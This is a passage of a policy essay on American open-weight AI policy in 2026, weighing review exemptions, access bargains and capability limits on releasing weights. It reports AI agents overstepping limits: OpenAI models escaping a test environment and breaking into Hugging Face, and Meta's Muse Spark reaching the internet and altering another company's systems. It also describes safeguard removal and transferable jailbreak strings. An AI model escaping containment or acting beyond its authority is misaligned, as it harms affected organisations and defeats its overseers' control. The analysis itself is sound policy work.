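On August 4, White House officials showed Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others the review framework that the June order had called for. The White House has not published the framework, so the public knows its contents only through anonymous sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three of them as saying that it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as one for models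 made by American companies, though Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for the review anyway.

The reports differ on how long the exemption might last:

- According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, open models could face review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capability.
- Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering an extension to open models, according to sources in Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.
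- The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

A breakthrough is the closest thing to a stated condition for ending the exemption. The reports do not explain what would count as a breakthrough, who would decide, or whether the review would come before publication. The wording reported by Axios protects models already released but does not, on its face, rule out reviewing a model before its release.

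Officials' reasons must be inferred from their other statements. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said in July that the president's goals depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Kratsios had defended open innovation during the Kimi dispute. Starting with closed models was also practical because open ones did not yet match the best American systems. And a week before the meeting, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its advanced models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

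Critics objected to both the exemption and the secrecy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models are largely Chinese, and told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thought the policy might help Chinese open developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the tests might need to be classified but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

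### Decisions since the exemption

Federal support for American open models has been less visible than the praise for them. A White House technology strategy in August listed 15 critical technologies but did not mention open weights in its 24 pages, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The science office still had to deliver a separate AI plan then, so the omission may not mean much.

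The review framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question bears directly on an access bargain, because a government that had negotiated for American models would need to know whether the unpublished framework might block their delivery.

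On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. The order was originally dated July 24, the day of the industry letter, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that it also covers other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. The stated danger was that federal data would reach China. That is a real concern with DeepSeek's own app, but a much weaker one when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own machines. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

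On November 24, the Commerce Department added more companies to the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which also makes open models. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the department acted because it suspected AI chips were being diverted to China. The listing was not a response to anything Alibaba had published.

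### The pattern seen from abroad

Neither of Washington's main decisions of 2026 suits an access bargain. In June it cut off partners' access to closed models, and in August it chose not to review American open models.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing closed models and exempting American open ones. The most capable models are closed, so dangerous abilities will probably appear there first, and the government can control access to a closed model. American open models are less capable, so exempting them adds little risk for now and helps them compete with Kimi and DeepSeek.

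But the case for the exemption weakens as American open models improve. The government could have Fable switched off in an evening, so a mistake in reviewing it could be fixed. A review of an open-weight model can prevent harm only in the weeks before publication. The exemption therefore does the most harm when one of these models crosses the NSA's threshold.

The June directive also changes what an American offer is worth. Take the earlier bargain, in which *v* is the value to state B of American models, *f* the value of the best free model and *c* the cost of the limits B accepts. Let *q* be the share of the time that B expects Washington to cut it off. If B falls back on the free model during those periods but still has to observe the limits, signing pays only if

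(1 − *q*)(*v* − *f*) > *c*.

With *v* at 10, *f* at 5 and *c* at 3, B can tolerate being cut off up to 40% of the time. If free models improve and *f* rises to 6, that limit falls to 25%. Better open models therefore make a foreign government less willing to risk being cut off by the United States.

An 18-day outage lasts only about 5% of a year and would barely change the sum. A foreign government would worry more about a long outage during a dispute with Washington, when it might need the models most.

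The directive showed that Washington will hold back a leading American company's product at real commercial cost, which an American negotiator could cite as evidence of resolve. But Lutnick's letter restricted use by foreigners, under criteria nobody outside the government has seen. Another government deciding whether to limit its own AI programme would want evidence that Washington will also restrain American companies when the benefit goes to other countries.

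## The case for promoting American open models

Supporters of American open models expect people around the world to build on open models whatever Washington decides, and they want those models to be American. At a security conference in August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted to make American open source "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

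The best-known statement of the case is the industry letter of July 24, which Microsoft published with about 270 signatories. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept tight control of their code and now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let a small firm use an advanced model without training one, make developers compete on price, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because each is a single point of failure and can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect.

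### Displacement to Chinese models

The geopolitical argument is that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, and many cannot depend entirely on closed ones, so they will adapt an open model to their own languages, laws and software. Whoever supplies that model gains influence over technical standards and earns some of the commercial returns. If American companies withhold their weights, the supplier will be Chinese. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that restricting American weights would probably not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models.

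There is good evidence that Chinese models are already ahead in use. A Just Security contributor reports that they accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face and that developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, put the Chinese share at 80% among developers who build with open-source tools. Some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The Just Security contributor concedes that downloads are a rough measure because many never lead to a product.

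But China took this lead while the United States restricted no weights, so American restrictions cannot be the cause. Ramaswamy and Perault, who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, think the threat of restrictions discouraged developers from openness after ChatGPT appeared. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who campaigns for American open models, gave a simpler explanation on Interconnects in 2025, which is that releasing them has little business value. The Chinese government encourages its developers to be open. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that Chinese policy documents consistently present openness as a way to rely less on foreign technology.

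If Lambert is right, leading American open models will require funding as well as permission to publish. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that federal agencies give open models a fair chance in procurement, that research grants require open release of non-sensitive results, and that a new national institute offer startups cheap computing power.

The argument also depends on Beijing continuing to let Chinese companies release open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cited reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and doubted that it would long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards. If China did restrict them, American withholding would no longer lead other countries to rely on Chinese suppliers.

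Even if China keeps publishing open models, the goal of displacing them justifies less than its supporters sometimes want. An American open model has to be about as good as the best Chinese one to compete with it. An American company doesn't need to publish a model far above that level, except perhaps to win users faster.

### Copies that a government can keep

The Action Plan favours open models partly because many governments hold data that they cannot send to a foreign company. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops this point in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, noting that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A country without such chips can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Gomes thinks restrictions designed for rich countries would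 leave poorer ones more dependent on foreign infrastructure.

The June directive against Anthropic's models strengthened this argument. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open weights as a hedge against a supplier withdrawing access to a closed model. Local copies also keep working when the network fails. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

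*Sovereign by necessity?* points out that an open model is a hedge only to the extent that a state has the hardware to run it. The state also keeps only the version it has downloaded and depends on a foreign developer for the next one. If Washington began telling allies which foreign open models they may use, it would control both the closed model and its open substitute.

However sound the argument is, a good local copy also makes an American access bargain worth less.

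### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 9, 2026, an AI agent began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. By the time it stopped on July 13, it had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Staff had to separate the successful actions from the failures and decoys to learn what the agent had reached.

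Hugging Face first submitted the attack logs to closed models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, so the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

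The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and work out the real damage. This took hours rather than the usual days. No attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

Supporters of open models cited the case in their favor. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company was more careful in its own disclosure than either man had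 been. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Another remedy is to vet defenders, which would spare them many refusals. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme so that Hugging Face's staff could use OpenAI's models for defence. But a victim would have to enrol before an attack, and would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company.

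The attacker's identity is evidence for both sides. The agent ran on the closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, which supports the letter's warning that closed models can fail too. But OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals for the test, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same to it. Uren expected open models to be capable of similar hacking soon.

GLM 5.2 was also already public, and weaker than the models that carried out the attack. The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control, but much weaker evidence that they need the weights of the world's best model.

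### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The July letter says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out when withholding weights would hurt defenders more than attackers. A well-funded attacker who cannot download a model may steal it, distil it or buy access through a middleman, but a volunteer who maintains software usually can't.

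Suppose the members of a group find an adequate substitute at a steady rate *λ* per year. After *t* years, the chance that one of them still has none is

*e*^(−*λt*).

An immediate release would have added the same amount to that person's chance of having the capability by then. In Commey's baseline, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, release has added 39 percentage points to an adversary's chance and 50 to a defender's, so withholding lowers defenders' chances more.

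Commey warns that this does not show release is better. Opportunistic attackers, such as an amateur with no budget, have almost no other way to get the capability. Their *λ* is close to zero, so release raises their chance of getting it by nearly 100 percentage points. Whether release is better then depends on how many such people there are, how much harm they can do and how quickly defenders put the model to use. Commey compares four policies, from hosted access to weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

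Dario Amodei made a related objection when he replied to the letter on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly. Even if everyone had the same model, a defence would take years to develop and distribute in the best case.

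The letter's claim about researchers has a similar weakness. Outsiders can examine open weights and find faults that the developer missed, but the developer cannot recall the faulty version. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. But Lambert (2026) notes in *6 months to live for open models* that unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test. He argues that closed access has yet to prove as secure as its supporters assume.

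### Activity that is harder to see

Gomes argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative moves its use out of sight, as some people turn to informal copies and others to suppliers outside Western regulation. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. He also notes that the United States tried and failed in the 1990s to stop the spread of strong encryption, which was as easy to copy as model weights are.

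Encryption is the closest of the three precedents, because the other two concern chips and public AI services. Open weights are also hard to supervise. Gomes acknowledges that people now run compressed models on home computers, where their use can't be monitored as it can on a cloud service. Publishing more weights would allow more of this unmonitored use. A restriction might drive determined users underground and still leave most ordinary use with companies that can monitor it.

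Gomes adds that fine-tuning can undo the safety training of closed models as well as open ones. He cites an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning API, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. However, the company that runs an API can fix such a weakness or ban the customer.

### Who signed, and what they want exempted

Most signatories of the July letter would profit from what it recommends, as *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. OpenAI may want fewer officials involved in its releases. Lambert likewise accuses Anthropic, which is on the other side, of seeking rules on distillation that would remove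 its Chinese competitors.

These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they affect what readers can infer from the signatures. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their best models closed, so their support for open weights doesn't show that they would publish frontier ones. Replit benefits from cheap open models whether they are American or Chinese, so its interest in American leadership is weak.

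The largest gap in the case is that it shows open models are useful without showing why they should escape review. Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it took effect. That objection would apply equally to closed models, which the administration reviews. The letter's signatories praise rigorous testing and admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A review of up to 30 days before publication would preserve nearly all the benefits they describe.

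The better argument for an exemption is that reviews can become bans. Lambert feared that the government would delay powerful open models indefinitely, and that the permitted level of capability would rise more slowly for them because closed companies lobby more effectively. Small developers also have fewer lawyers to handle a review. These concerns favour clear deadlines and an exemption for weaker models. According to Lambert's account of a June meeting, the open-model company Reflection AI itself asked for exemptions based on capability. The August framework went further and exempted open models as a class.

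### A bargain over chips or conduct

The July letter does not discuss international agreements. Lambert says that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, because users could get a model banned in America from somewhere else. He thinks such an agreement is a long way off. He objects to the United States acting alone, so his position leaves room for a bargain that China joins.

Others would have an agreement rely on the firms that provide access to models instead of on withheld weights. Stout (2026) recommends this approach to policymakers in *Open Models, Closed Minds* because these firms are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This would work for open models that people use through a hosting company, but it would not reach a criminal group or an army that runs its own copy.

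Gomes would govern the chips. He proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and suggests three rules to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only as approved copies on verified hardware.
- Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

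Several parties would have to sign before anyone could restrict a chip remotely. That would make an American promise easier to believe, because Washington could not cut off a partner by itself, as it did in June. The United States also has a strong position because Nvidia designs most leading AI chips.

The scheme is years from working at the frontier. Existing chips lack the necessary features and will stay in use for a long time, and most of today's secure computing systems run on ordinary processors that are too slow for the largest models. The scheme also reduces openness more than its author suggests, because a frontier model that may run only as an approved copy is not open-weight in the usual sense, even if its developer distributes weights that work only on approved chips.

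## The case for withholding frontier weights

Under Gomes's scheme, the public could no longer download a frontier model and run it freely. Other researchers have argued for that result more directly since at least 2023. They want the most capable weights to stay private, though few want to ban open-weight models in general. Some add that the United States must accept this limit for its own companies before it asks anyone else to.

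### Who holds the position

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 probably did not pose the worst dangers. But they expected some models in the near future to be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". Developers could instead release such models in stages, or give outside researchers supervised access. Because some companies might not do this voluntarily, Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safe practice with tools such as licences, liability and fines.

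The words "at least initially" make the position easier to negotiate over. A government could promise to delay publishing each dangerous model until defences improve, and companies and other states would give up less than under a permanent ban.

Later proposals moved from company practice to agreements between states. Proposals to ban publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models circulated widely before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international red line against releasing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills.

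The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would intervene before a model's release by forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much computation in training, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much, so no member country could train another model on that scale, whether or not it meant to publish the weights.

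Among the large developers, Anthropic comes closest to this position but does not quite hold it. In the July reply on Anthropic's website, chief executive Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests would work only if China took part. Whether a model's weights were withheld would depend on the results.

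### Why publication looks too dangerous

Current tests cannot show that a frontier model is safe to publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state weapons programme. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, so this uncertainty is a reason to wait.

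This reasoning needs a limit, because no test can prove a weak model safe either, and weak open models have done a lot of good. Supporters of withholding weights still need positive evidence of danger to decide which models to withhold.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Seger and colleagues reported that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting one line of code. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the guardrails.

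Publishing one model's weights can help people defeat the safeguards on other models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that defeat safeguards. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Non-state actors probably gain the most from publication because they have few other ways to get the capability, a point Commey makes about opportunistic attackers. The computing power that frontier models require offers some protection, but Tse and colleagues describe a way around part of it. A skilled team removes the safeguards and posts the altered copy for people who could not do this themselves. Those people would still have to find or rent the hardware to run it.

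Rival governments share an interest in stopping this kind of misuse. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons for that reason. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that US and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

### Something to offer

An access bargain also has to offer something that other governments cannot get free, and state B can always download the best foreign open model. If that model is worth 6 to B, withholding an American model worth 5 adds nothing to Washington's offer, while publishing one worth 9 leaves Washington with less to offer. For the bargain, Washington therefore needs to withhold only weights that would beat the best foreign open model. American open models could still compete with Kimi and DeepSeek.

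### The argument from example

A state cannot easily ask others to accept limits that it tells its own companies not to adopt. Hendrycks and colleagues make a version of this argument about chips, and it applies to weights for two reasons. First, if Washington encourages companies to publish weights now, another country has little reason to expect it to stop once that country has signed an agreement. Second, a minister there who orders a national AI company to keep its weights private will have to explain why the company's American competitors may publish theirs.

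MacCarthy adds that the August exemption wasted leverage, because Chinese developers would have a reason to cooperate if Washington required a safety review for every model, open or closed, before it could enter the American market. He wanted the United States to bring up joint controls on dangerous models at the safety talks with China planned for September.

Whether the United States must go first is less clear. In its draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the United States and China move together because it thinks an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But that pause would halt development, whereas a company that only withholds its weights can keep improving its models and selling access to them. The United States could therefore withhold weights first and give up much less than it would by pausing first.

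The low cost of withholding weights also makes it a weak signal. Most leading American developers already keep their best weights private because it is profitable, and a foreign government has no reason to see that as restraint. By Fearon's logic of costly signals, that government would learn more from a rule that stopped an American company from publishing weights it wanted to publish. Washington's legal power to impose such a rule is in dispute. The best evidence on whether one state's restraint changes other states' behaviour comes from nuclear diplomacy.

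### What developers have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhang describes the policies that followed as "if-then commitments", under which a company adds certain protections or restricts access if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Nearly all of these policies cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company writes its own thresholds, and Zhang doubts that anyone knows whether the promises would hold under pressure.

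These are promises about risk, and a company can often keep them by adding filters to a hosted model. In effect, they commit the company to withholding weights only when no safeguard that would still work after publication is good enough.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, went further than most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast, which roughly means giving up a credible commitment.

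Conditional promises replaced it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), they apply to models that could replace the company's whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
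- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match their protections or delay until it can.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The company's change log (Anthropic, 2026) shows two more revisions by the end of May, mainly to outside review and the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

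Although the policy does not explicitly promise to keep weights private, it recommends that all frontier developers show that even the theft of their weights would not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. A model that needs protection from theft to meet this standard could hardly meet it once its weights were published.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and asked why any other company should commit if Anthropic could not. Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) pairs the company's voluntary steps with proposed principles for legislation. The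 pause is real restraint, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack. OpenAI's leadership decides, on the advice of an internal safety group, and may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires internal approval before general release once a model reaches a "critical capability level". Neither company promised to keep frontier weights private as a rule. OpenAI told Axios that it saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but it did not explain how that would work (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

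Meta has alternated between withholding and publishing its weights. In 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but they leaked about a week later. That July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Its 2025 framework called for keeping high-risk models inside the company and stopping development of critical-risk ones. In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 only through an API, but MacCarthy reports that it planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2.

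On August 5 Meta disclosed that a contractor's mistake during a security test had let Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. MacCarthy objects that the federal exemption would spare version 1.2 a review simply because Meta meant to publish it. Meta's choices also show that a foreign government can infer little from an American company's current practice, which may change with the next version.

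**Developers of open models.** An American start-up such as Reflection AI exists to publish open weights, so withholding them would mean giving up its product. The most explicit rule for open-weight models comes from China. Under the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers should suspend a release when a model crosses a red line for dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Developers still judge their own models under this rule, but an American negotiator could cite the rule as evidence that Chinese companies might accept limits.

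### Replies to the case for withholding

The strongest objection to withholding weights is that foreign developers will publish similar models anyway. MacCarthy answers that a ban could still apply to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a dangerous model much harder for ordinary users to obtain. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach hosts abroad, and that only international cooperation, above all with China, would solve that problem.

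Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses the same lag to argue against acting now. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, so they should reveal a danger in time to prepare for it, and a ban doesn't need political effort yet. But preparing for a new virus could take much longer than six months. The lead is more useful to an access bargain, because partners would receive each new model as it arrived. A steady lag could therefore sustain the offer for years, if partners gained more from having models six months newer than they lost by accepting the limits.

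The objection that withholding weights concentrates power is harder to answer. If frontier weights stay private, a few companies and the governments with authority over them decide who may use the best AI. Seger and colleagues recommend supervised access, which helps researchers but lets the company choose which ones get it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admit that their proposed treaty would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but reply that an unchecked race could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. That reply supports stopping development, but it doesn't help a government that must depend on an American company's servers. Such a government would want guarantees that neither the company nor the US government could revoke at will.

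Critics also suspect the motives of companies that develop closed models. Axios points out that they would benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and David Sacks warns of regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the largest companies. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei replies that he opposes protectionist bans, which would shield American companies from competition without stopping criminals.

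The argument does not depend on Anthropic, because most of Seger's co-authors worked at universities and research institutes with no model to sell. But a foreign government would be right to discount restraint that also protects a company's revenue. Anthropic's November pause is better evidence of sincerity because it delays sales, but it is not evidence of whether the US government would ever stop Meta from publishing its weights.

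## The case for releasing weights only below a capability limit

Amodei wants the decision to keep weights private to depend on test results, and Reflection AI has asked for capability-based exemptions from review. Both ideas assume a capability limit. Companies could publish any model below it but would have to withhold a model above it or share it with only some users.

If the limit also bound American companies, Washington could promote American open models and ask other governments for restraint under a single policy. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues thought the United States might encourage openness up to some threshold and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. The August 2026 framework instead exempted American open models without specifying a capability level at which the exemption would end.

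The policy would work differently depending on whether the limit was based on the best Chinese model, a level of danger, a waiting period or the kind of user.

### A ceiling at the level of the best Chinese model

Under a relative ceiling, American companies could publish models that match the best Chinese open model but not models that exceed it. People in Washington discussed this idea in July 2026. Firms such as Reflection AI had recently pitched the administration a new framework for open models, and Semafor reported talk of an executive order. The August review framework did not include a ceiling.

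A relative ceiling is appealing because attackers gain little from a second model no better than one they can already download. The ceiling would also preserve the value of an American access offer, and American companies could still compete on price, languages and support.

Thinking Machines, an American developer, made a similar comparison before it published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and an experiment in which Thinking Machines retrained the models to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also asked whether Inkling would make a harmful ability easier to use, which a comparison of test scores can miss. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters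 and needs a lot of hardware. An American model with the same score that ran on one workstation would make the same ability available to many more people.

The ceiling also rises with every stronger Chinese release, however dangerous the model. When OpenAI justified an open release partly by comparing it with existing models, Özcan and colleagues objected that this was "a moving target". If a Chinese company published a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus, the ceiling would allow American companies to do the same the next day. And if Beijing restricted new open weights, as Uren's sources suggested it might, American open models would stop improving for reasons unrelated to their safety.

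A relative ceiling would also prevent American open models from being the best, which is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's goal of "leading" open models. If China adopted the same rule, neither country could publish a model better than the other's best, and open models from both would stay at today's level. If only the United States had the rule, Chinese companies would determine how capable American open models could be.

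### A fixed limit on dangerous ability

An absolute limit depends on what a model could help someone do, so it doesn't change when a rival publishes something. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, proposed a red line at helping someone do the work of an expert virologist.

Anthropic supports mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with a full exemption for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, be required to pass such tests before entering the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later testing found a flaw, but this would work only for hosted models.

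The main difficulty is agreeing on a measure. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged, based on tests it did not disclose, that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an update to R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Without a common test, nobody could settle whether R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't show this.

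A Just Security contributor suggests that a neutral international agency could do the testing. The contributor points out that China already makes developers submit public AI models to its internet regulator, so Chinese companies are used to having models reviewed before release. But the regulator checks political and other content, which requires none of the expertise needed to judge a biological risk. As a model for keeping a limit up to date, Özcan and colleagues point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether new chemistry affects the Chemical Weapons Convention.

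A limit on particular dangers might restrict developers less than a limit on general ability. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from specific documents on protocols and reagents. A developer who removed those documents from the training data might be able to publish a very capable model that stayed below a biological limit. The company calls this an open question, because a model that reasons well enough might work out the missing knowledge.

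### A delay before publication

A company could also sell access to a model first and publish the weights after a set period, giving defenders time to prepare. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release open "analog" versions of their closed models after a specified lag, each capped at a small fraction of the original's size.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws and announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

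eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a detached observer. The delay was modest. Moonshot took 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights after launching the model.

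Two weeks was also short for the work defenders had to do. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. At the announcement, 53 were public and Z.ai was keeping the details of the other 2,383 private under embargo, according to the news site baeke.info (2026). Disclosing the rest before the weights came out would have meant about 170 a day. Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes. But the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years, which suggests that many of the projects had few people available to repair them.

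A longer delay would help more with software than with biology. A maintainer can often fix a flaw in days once someone reports it, whereas Amodei expects a defence against a new virus to take years. A six-month delay in releasing a biological model would give an attacker six months less to use it before a defence was ready, but most of the vulnerable population would still be unprotected when the weights came out.

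### Access in tiers

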